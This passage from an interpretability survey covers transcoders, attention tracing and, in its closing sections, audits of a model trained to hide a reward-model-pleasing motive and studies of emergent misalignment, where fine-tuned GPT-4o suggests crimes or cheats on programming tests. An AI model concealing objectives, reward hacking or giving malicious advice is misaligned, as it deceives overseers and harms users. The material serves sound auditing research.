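In a language model, nobody knows the true steps to compare with. Small models built by hand avoid this problem. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a model with one layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

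$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each output depends on only one input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these same functions. Olah then added many copies of one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, to the training data. The transcoder then learned an additional feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$. The original model has no such mechanism and treats $p$ like any other input.

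The sparsity penalty explains why. Reproducing $p$ with the correct functions takes three active features, one for each input that equals 1. A feature for the whole pattern does it alone, for instance

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

On $p$ the expression in brackets equals 1, so the output is exactly right, but for the wrong reason. A slight decrease in $x_2$ would lower all three outputs of this feature, whereas in the original model it would lower only $y_2$. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether such a feature formed. The feature was already visible when a repeated input made up 5% of the data.

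Language models memorise some texts, and a feature for one of those texts correctly describes the model. But the dictionary's training data also contain repeated texts, so a feature for a particular sentence might reflect memorisation by either the language model or the transcoder.

### A transcoder that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses a toy model that resembles the Dallas question more closely, because it needs an intermediate result. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Its first layer has four neurons:

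$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, then $e$ and $h$ equal 1, $f$ and $g$ equal 0, and $i = \text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, which stands for "true". If only one of the pairs differs, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four detect the four input combinations for which the answer is "true", one each, and the other four detect pairs that don't differ. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders can't do this, because the second one receives only what is present after the first layer, and here they recovered the actual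 step.

The difference appears if a researcher sets $e$ to zero in the example after the first layer has run. The original model then computes $i = \text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. In the CLT, $i$ comes straight from the inputs, so it should remain 1.

The skipped step makes the dictionary cheaper. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, an active feature costs

$$\tanh\bigl(c\,\|W_{\text{dec}}\|\,a\bigr)$$

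where $a$ is its activation, $c$ is a constant and $\|W_{\text{dec}}\|$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. With $c = a = 1$, a first-layer feature that writes to both layers costs $\tanh(1.41) \approx 0.89$. Two separate features, one in each layer, cost $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$. The loss also charges only for features that are active on a given input, so a long lookup table is no more expensive than a short one if each entry is rarely used.

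A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs. A language model receives far more varied text, and a dictionary of limited size may have to represent intermediate steps because it can't store every combination.

### Signs of skipping in language models

The evidence from real models is indirect. When the researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small, often more than three times as many features were active in its first layer as in later ones. In per-layer transcoders trained together on the same data, active features were spread roughly evenly across layers. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared the open CLT by Hanna and Piotrowski with Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders. Nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contributions grew steadily with depth.

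CLTs skipping steps would explain both observations, but so would legitimate merging, as in the Copenhagen example, because a merged feature sits in the earliest layer where it occurs. Different groups also trained the Gemma dictionaries in different ways, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

In one example, Gemma 2 2B correctly continues the text of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph includes a feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing this feature changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence, so the effect is not tied to the memorised text. The researchers found no counterpart to the feature in the CLT graph, which suggested pure memorisation. The intervention shows that the verb feature can affect the answer, but not that the rest of the per-layer graph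 is right, and the researchers accept that the CLT might have the better account in this case.

For the Dallas prompt, the toy models give more reason to doubt the shortcut than the intermediate Texas step. In both toy models, the dictionary replaces general computation with something more direct or more memorised, without adding an intermediate step that wasn't there. A CLT could produce a direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin" by merging the two steps, so Haiku may use the shortcut less than the graph suggests, or not at all.

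### Proposed remedies

Olah proposes training transcoders to match both a layer's output and its Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each input. In the absolute-value example, the original model's Jacobian at $p$ links each output only to its corresponding input, while the memorising feature links all three. Penalising the difference between the Jacobians therefore raises the training loss when the transcoder uses that feature. Computing the full matrices would take too long, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same penalty on average.

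This removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and points out that a transcoder could get around the method by using barely active features with large weights. A perfect match to the Jacobian would not be desirable if the model stores features in superposition, because the Jacobian would then include interference that nobody wants to explain. The experiment covered only one layer, so it doesn't show whether the method would stop a CLT from skipping a layer.

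A more direct change would be to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that a feature that writes to two layers is penalized as much as two features. In an informal trial on CLTs for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. Each feature could also be limited to writing to the next few layers. With a limit of five, a CLT for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would need 120 decoder vectors for every feature it has per layer, instead of 351, so training would also take less compute. Steps within those five layers could still disappear.

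Whether a CLT's unfaithfulness matters depends on what the CLT is used for. Some researchers question whether it matters if the predictions are right. Two programs can multiply numbers by different procedures and agree on every input, and someone who only needs the product has no reason to care which one is running. By this standard, a CLT is at fault only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. That is reasonable for forecasting a model's behaviour, but the Dallas question is about the procedure. Anyone who plans to change the model's belief about the state, or to check whether it reasons or recalls, needs to know the actual steps. In the Boolean model, for example, the CLT is wrong about the first intervention on $e$ even though it is right about all 16 inputs.

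### Redundant features

Testing a graph by removing its features one at a time can also mislead. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) studied CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B on two tasks, one of them indirect object identification. Replacing a single feature's activation often had no effect on the output. Of the thousands of active features, on average only about 185 in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect.

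Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation. In Llama, for example, one feature responds to words that start with J and another to the name "Jacob". They measured such overlaps by comparing the effect $M$ of restoring two features together with the effects of restoring each alone:

$$M(\{f, g\}) - M(\{f\}) - M(\{g\})$$

If each feature alone restores 40% of the behaviour and both together restore 45%, the result is 45 − (40 + 40) = −35 percentage points. Removing only one of them lowers the restored share by just 5 points, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. For the two features in Llama, the result was −0.375.

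This also affects the choice of features for a circuit. On indirect object identification in Gemma, Chen and colleagues ranked features by the effect of patching each one and measured how far the resulting circuit's output was from the model's. Going from 50 features to 200 reduced the distance only from 0.81 to 0.76. When they ranked features by a gradient estimate instead, the same increase reduced it from 0.91 to 0.52, because the estimate could still order features whose individual effects were zero.

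The high correlation that Ameisen and colleagues report doesn't contradict this. They measured the effect on other features, mostly nearby ones, while Chen and colleagues measured the effect on the final output, by which point other features can have compensated. So a feature can have the effects shown in the graph even if removing it barely changes the output.

If removing one Texas feature changes nothing, that doesn't refute the Texas step. Researchers have to suppress the whole group of Texas features, which gives them more freedom to find the effect they want, because they can add features or increase the suppression strength until the answer changes. In one of the graphs by Ameisen and colleagues, suppressing a group with a single feature had only a minor effect at a strength of −1 but a clear effect at −5. Fixing the groups in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues did, limits this freedom.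 *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) adds a random set of features as a control, with the same number in each layer, drawn from outside all the labelled groups. If suppressing the random set does as much damage as suppressing the labelled group, the labels don't explain the effect.

### Testing for the state directly

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, studied the Dallas question in Gemma 3 4B without a feature dictionary. They read residual-stream vectors with a variant of the logit lens that accounts for how later layers typically transform a vector and provides a direction for each word. At the token "Dallas", the lens ranked "Texas" highly from layer 6 on. Removing the Texas direction at that token in layer 21 and adding the California direction at four times the strength changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%).

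Across a larger set of two-step questions, swapping the state or country at the city's token redirected up to 92–98% of the answers. The lens could also read the state or country at the last token, where the model produces its answer, but the model did not use it there. A lens or probe could not have revealed this difference without an intervention.

These results support the claim that Gemma uses an intermediate step. They can't confirm the same for Haiku, whose weights are not public. A swap at four times the usual strength also doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the step.

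A stricter test would use DAS to find a subspace for the state at the city's token, then swap in values from real prompts at their natural strength. Training it only on questions about capitals and testing it on other questions would separate the state from the answer. Suppose the base prompt mentions Dallas and the swapped value comes from a prompt about another city:

| Question about the state containing Dallas | Value from | If the subspace carries the state | If it carries the capital |
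|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Houston | Austin | Austin |
| Capital | Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Largest city | Oakland | Los Angeles | Not Los Angeles |

The last row is decisive because a subspace that encodes only "the answer is Sacramento" can't produce Los Angeles. The Houston row tests whether a new city in the same state leaves the answer unchanged. To check that the pathway isn't dormant in normal use, the researchers would also replace the state value with its average over many prompts. If the model normally uses the step, it should then fail on questions it previously answered correctly.

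Path patching can measure the shortcut separately. The researchers would replace Dallas with Oakland but hold the state subspace at its Texas value in every layer where it appears, so any shift from "Austin" towards "Sacramento" must have bypassed that subspace. If the answer stays "Austin", the model depends on the state. If it changes to "Sacramento", and swapping the state also changes the answer, the model has both routes, and the sizes of the two shifts show how much each can contribute.

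## Repeated names and multiple-choice questions: when attention does the work

The graph for the Dallas question held Haiku's attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on prompts like this one, where the patterns are not the crucial part of the computation. They also found many prompts where the model's main task is to find the right earlier word to copy, and they call their graphs "essentially useless" for these prompts.

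### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head does two separate calculations. Suppose it is working at position $q$ and can draw on position $k$. Apart from a constant scaling, it first computes a score from the residual-stream vectors at the two positions:

$$s_{qk} = x_q^\top\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query weights, which apply to $x_q$, and its key weights, which apply to $x_k$. A softmax turns the scores for all available positions into positive weights $A_{qk}$ that add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then adds the following vector to the stream at position $q$:

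$$\sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

Here $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output weights and determines what the head carries over from each position. Researchers call the two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Suppose a head at the last token gives a score of 3 to "Sally", 1 to "visiting" and 0 to "sad", and ignore the other tokens. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, for a total of 23.8. "Sally" therefore gets 20.1/23.8, or 84% of the attention. If the score for "Sally" fell to 0, its share would fall to 21%.

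An attribution graph treats the 84% as a constant, so it has no connection through which a feature could change it.

Patching can separate the two parts because a researcher can overwrite a head's keys and values independently. If the researcher replaces the values at "Sally" with those from a prompt about Aunt Karen, the model should answer "Karen", as a graph with fixed attention predicts. If the researcher instead replaces only the keys, using those from a prompt about Doctor Sally, a head that looks for whatever followed "Aunt" should attend to "Sally" much less, which the graph cannot predict.

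### Two accounts of "Sally"

Haiku completes the prompt with "Sally". In the graph by Ameisen and colleagues, features for "Sally" at its earlier mention connect directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph therefore shows that Haiku copied the name, but not why it copied "Sally" rather than "visiting".

Elhage and colleagues had already explained how induction heads continue repeated sequences in smaller models, namely transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to "Sally" and copy it. The rule works for any repeated pair of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be seen as a step backwards from this account.

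The causal evidence for induction heads comes from ablation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Olsson and colleagues (2022) for the standard example, a head that predicts "Potter" after "Harry" when "Harry Potter" has already appeared. Removing such heads largely prevents the model from doing tasks of this kind. But ablation removes both a head's choice of position and what it copies, so it shows that the head is needed but can't by itself establish that the head chooses positions by matching the preceding token. In the two-layer models, that part of the explanation came from the weights.

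### The year World War II ended

Another prompt asks Haiku what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct answer, and from a direct path from the token "B". Neither explains how Haiku chose 1945.

Ameisen and colleagues then searched by hand and found three features that are active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. So the dictionary contained features useful for the hypothesis, although the graph had not connected them to the choice. The researchers conjectured that Haiku copies the label "B" to the position of "1945", marks that position as correct, and searches for the mark when it answers. Alternatively, they suggested, a shared tag might group "B" with "1945"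 and let the last position attend directly to "B".

Two groups had studied multiple-choice answering without a dictionary. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. It covered only how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer. The smaller Chinchilla models could not do this step. On a standard test, when they had to give the letter, the 7B model scored 26%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the 70B model scored 68%.

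The researchers first computed how much each head and MLP adds directly to the score of the correct letter, relative to the average of the four letters. This takes one forward pass per prompt for all 5,200 components. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. The researchers then patched these components with activations from a question whose correct answer had a different letter. Patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance on that second question.

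The 45 included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Patching components one at a time also showed that head 18 in layer 24 is important. Its direct contribution to the output is modest, but it moves information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. As in the conjecture about Haiku, the model uses the content of the right answer to find its label.

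Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of a correct letter head to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. They changed the answer labels to find out what these dimensions encode. Neel Nanda, a co-author, explains in a summary that replacing the labels with random letters or numbers keeps each answer's place in the list, while shuffling A to D separates "second in the list" from "labelled B". The dimensions partly encode the place in the list, but this didn't fully explain the head's behaviour with random letters. Patching had located the heads in a very large model, but the exact rule they follow remained unclear.

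Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used smaller models and questions that required no prior knowledge, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by a list of four colours. They ran one version with "yellow" as answer A and another with it as B, and copied the residual stream at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time.

In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching changed the predicted letter at layer 24 but not before, and the later layers carried the new choice forward. Layer 24 was also the most important for HellaSwag, a harder test in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Across the three models studied, one to three middle layers determined the choice, mainly through their attention heads.

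The logit lens shows something patching alone would miss: in Olmo, the score of the chosen letter rises most in layers 26 and 29, after the choice is already present in the residual stream. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes favoured A, B, C or D at first and switched to the prompt's labels only in a late layer.

Both direct studies are precise because they change which letter is correct while keeping the form of the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues also keep the fact the same across their prompts. But patching a whole vector shows only that the choice passes through a layer, not which property of "yellow" made the heads select its label.

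### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part to Haiku's graphs. An attention score depends on two vectors, and a dictionary can rewrite each of them as a sum of features. If the query position has features $v_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the key position has features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$, then the score is

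$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\,\bigl(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\bigr)$$

plus terms for the constant part of each vector (the bias) and for the reconstruction errors. Every term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, and the researcher reads the largest terms first. The number of pairs grows quickly. With a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions.

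The researcher also has to know which heads carried a connection in the graph. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and their effect can pass through a different head in each layer. With 12 heads per layer and five layers in between, each layer offers 12 heads or a way past them, which makes $13^5$, or about 371,000, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers. The share of head $h$ in the connection from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is then

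$$a_s\, a_t\,\bigl(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\bigr)\, A^{h}$$

where $A^h$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's.

The drawback is that connections through the MLPs are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, so they may hold only for the prompt in question. The researchers had also tried keeping the transcoders and adding a dictionary for attention, but errors built up across the layers and dominated the graph.

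The SAEs need not take much compute. By the estimate given earlier for Qwen3 1.7B, SAEs for all 28 layers would take about 14 H100-hours if one run of the model supplies the training data for all of them. The greater demand is probably on the researcher's time, since someone has to read the pairs for each important head.

Kamath and colleagues found both steps of induction on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. One set of heads connects "Aunt" to a "last token was Aunt" feature at the position of "Sally". These heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" because features for first names on the query side interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. Another set, at the second "Aunt", attends to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

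To test the second step, they took the heads that contributed most to copying the name and scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only when calculating these heads' attention scores, leaving what the heads would copy unchanged. When they removed the features, Haiku no longer repeated "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This tests why the heads attend to "Sally" better than ablating the heads would.

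The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of all heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Changing one head at a time can therefore miss the effect, as with redundant features.

Haiku's second step responds to a category as well as a repeated token, so it is broader than the rule in the two-layer models. Both kinds of matching appear when Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" in a variant prompt containing "Aunt Mary Sue". "Mary" features interact with "token after Mary" features, and "name of aunt or uncle" features interact with each other. The two pairs contribute independently. Changing the first mention to "Uncle Sally" could help to separate them, because exact matching of "Aunt" would fail but matching by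 category should still direct some attention to the name.

For the World War II question, the pairs supported the conjecture about the "correct answer" features. The relevant heads tend to attend to positions with these features whatever the query, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened the features on the tokens of answer B and, in further runs, strengthened them on the tokens of A or C. They report that the resulting changes in Haiku's answer confirmed the mechanism.

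How Haiku recognises 1945 as correct is only partly known. The "correct answer" features seem to receive input from features for the end of the war and for 1945 in that context, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

A simpler question shows one way a model can do this. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which Haiku first recalls the banana's colour and then compares. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Haiku may check the year in a similar way, though these experiments don't test that.

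The listed pairs explain a head's score for one position, but its attention depends on the scores for all positions. In the earlier example, "Sally" would also get more attention if the score for "visiting" fell. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every position, including pairs that lower a score, but they still have to look for the important pairs by hand.

### Dictionaries for attention

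Pairs of features explain a head's behaviour on one prompt, but the head itself may be a poor unit. He and colleagues cite a study that failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2. One possible reason is attention superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and one job is spread over several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe four attempts at Anthropic to learn better units, with results they present as preliminary:

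| Method | What it learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention replacement layer | Many simple heads that together imitate one layer | Some induction heads, but messy results and training problems |
| Multitoken transcoder | Features that move between positions along mixtures of the original attention patterns | Readable induction features, but no explanation of the patterns |
| SAE on attention outputs | Features of what the heads in a layer write | Moderately useful in graphs, but often easy to guess without it |
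| QK diagonalisation | Matched query and key features that reproduce the attention pattern | About 1,000 induction features did nearly all the work, and the reconstruction stayed poor |

The multitoken transcoders also provided evidence for attention superposition. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

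He and colleagues had more success with a replacement layer called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). It uses thousands of heads to imitate the output of an attention layer, with only a small fraction of them active at each token. Each head writes in a single direction, like an SAE feature, and groups of heads share their query and key weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has about 32,000 Lorsa heads in place of 32 ordinary ones, with 128 active per token.

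The replacement layers have 512 million parameters each, or about 16 billion across all 32 layers, twice as many as Llama. He et al. trained them on up to 800 million tokens. At six FLOP per parameter and token, training on 800 million tokens would take around 44 H100-hours at half of peak speed, not counting the compute needed to run Llama. Real training runs can take several times as long.

In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Lorsa found separate induction heads for surnames, for abbreviations and for Italian text. One Lorsa head predicts "you" when the current word came before "you" earlier in the text, as in "thank you". Its query side responds to the current word and its key side to a "you" that followed the same word, so it works as the older account of induction describes, but for one particular word. In the original model, two heads share this job almost equally. An automated test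 of readability found no significant difference between Lorsa heads and SAE features in 15 of 24 comparisons. Lorsa did better in six and worse in three.

Another approach is to retrain the model to use fewer attention connections. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B by penalizing every connection between two tokens while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its possible attention connections and OLMo 0.44%. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, patching showed that the sparse GPT-2 relied on far fewer heads, and these had the typical induction pattern. Connections in its attribution graphs also passed through fewer heads. But these results apply to the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same answers through the many connections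 that the penalty removed.

Publicly available graphs began to include attention in 2026, when *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that combine transcoders with Lorsa heads, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Each attention node lists the query and key features that contributed most to where it attends (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*). Anyone studying this model can now form a hypothesis about an attention pattern without training a dictionary, then test it by patching keys and values separately.

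Other recent tools start from the model's heads. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals in tokens that cause a head to attend to those tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for investigating heads, modelled on the displays researchers use to see how a feature behaves across many texts. Such a display could show whether the heads that found "Sally" also find other relatives, or do something unrelated in most texts.

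## Concealed objectives and unexpected misconduct: searching without a hypothesis

The researchers in all the previous cases knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but someone auditing a new model often doesn't. The model may have a fault that nobody has seen yet, and an auditor can't write a contrasting pair of prompts without knowing what to contrast. A dictionary looks well suited to this situation because the auditor can read through its labelled features without starting from a hypothesis.

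In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security holes in code. They warned that a model can know about lies without telling them. An honest model's deception feature could activate on a novel with a dishonest character. An auditor therefore needs a way to tell which of the millions of features matter for the model's own conduct.

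### A model with a hidden motive

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published an auditing exercise on a model they had trained to have a particular motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that pursued whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a separate network that scores a language model's answers, and developers often use those scores to train the language model.

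The model learned this in two stages. The researchers first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

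*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to that training data. Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues later replaced them with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents and failed with one trained on text without them. The first SAE may have been an indirect way to search the training data, or SAEs may learn only concepts that are common in their own training text. Either way, an SAE would help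 less with a motive that its training text doesn't mention.

A plain text search can do as well. In their rerun of the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some agents a search tool for the model's training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search later training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from that data and spent most of their searches there.

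### Emergent misalignment with a dictionary

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. One model was fine-tuned only on wrong advice about cars. When a user asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

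Bad advice about cars doesn't obviously lead to bank robbery, so the researchers had no clear hypothesis about what connected them. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of text. They then compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i \mid \text{fine-tuned model}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i \mid \text{original model}\bigr]$$

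From this ranking they narrowed down the list in three steps:

1. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increase over nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, adding the feature's direction to the activation at every token, and kept the 40 that most increased misaligned answers.
3. They tried 15 steering strengths for each of the 40, discarded any strength that made more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

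The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat data, it responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, especially by asking it to play a character without scruples. When used to detect these role-play prompts, the feature ranks a random one above a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

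Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering away from it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. The first result is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the features for their effect on the same prompts. The suppression in other models is better evidence, as is a test in which the researchers added the direction to the original model and measured how well that model predicted the fine-tuning data. The model's loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. This suggests that training would strengthen the feature because the model already contains a character who gives bad advice, and playing that character makes the training examples easier to predict. The character's other bad habits then appear in unrelated answers.

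The procedure assumed some knowledge of the fault, because the 44 prompts came from an existing test for misalignment and the steering experiments used a misalignment grader. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona ranked 58th out of 2.1 million features, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading the labels in order would have found all four within the first hundred. Two of the other six features fell outside the top thousand, and the researchers don't know how the steering step would work without a test for the behaviour.

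Reading labels also reintroduces the researcher's expectations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 features with the largest increase for each subject, then chooses among them by hand, favouring those whose labels mention jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or mockery. This is sensible if one expects that kind of misconduct, but it could miss a fault whose feature has an innocuous label.

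The toxic persona feature might also serve as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the feature's activation rose substantially with 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

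The feature doesn't react to every kind of misconduct, though. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text made some models slightly incoherent and produced some misaligned answers, but the feature changed little. A monitor built on it would have missed these answers. Ranking features by how much they increase also leaves out those that fine-tuning weakens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found several weakened features that restored good behaviour when researchers strengthened them again. Suppressing many of the most effective ones in the original model caused little misalignment, so they seem to protect against misalignment without being its opposite.

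### Emergent misalignment with a mean difference

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied the same phenomenon without a dictionary. As Wang and colleagues summarise their work, they collected aligned and misaligned completions from a fine-tuned model and subtracted the average activations:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{misaligned}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{aligned}]$$

Adding $v$ to the activations of an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing this direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. This causal result is much the same as OpenAI's, but the method needs only a set of sorted completions, whereas OpenAI used a dictionary and 136 billion tokens of training text.

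The methods differ in what a researcher needs at the start and gets at the end. The mean difference needs examples of the misconduct with labels, so somebody must have noticed it already. It also gives a single direction without a name. Suppose that misaligned completions raise a toxic-persona feature by 2 and a sarcasm feature by 1. The mean difference is then

$$v = 2\,d_{\text{toxic}} + d_{\text{sarcasm}}$$

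Steering along $v$ always changes both in this proportion, and a researcher can't tell from the vector that it has two parts. The distinction matters for GPT-4o, where steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misconduct, but needed a sorted set of examples for each kind. A researcher with an existing dictionary can compare $v$ with its decoder directions and read the labels of the closest ones.

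Wang and colleagues write that SAEs let them progress faster than simpler methods would have. This is one team's experience, not a measurement, and they had the resources to train the dictionary. They also call their case a relatively straightforward audit because the misconduct was already known and easy to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that a dictionary from the base model remained usable.

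Direct methods don't always need labels. An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can run both versions on the same ordinary prompts and subtract their activations. Minder and colleagues (2025) gave these differences to an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The auditor still has to put the differences into words. Minder and colleagues did this by inserting them into other prompts and by steering with them. Finding a suitable steering strength took about 100 trial responses for each task.

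### Tools that put activations into words

An activation oracle does the translation directly. It is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study and give it a prompt that contains question marks as placeholders, followed by a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder, they add the activation $v$ they want to interpret to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

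$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

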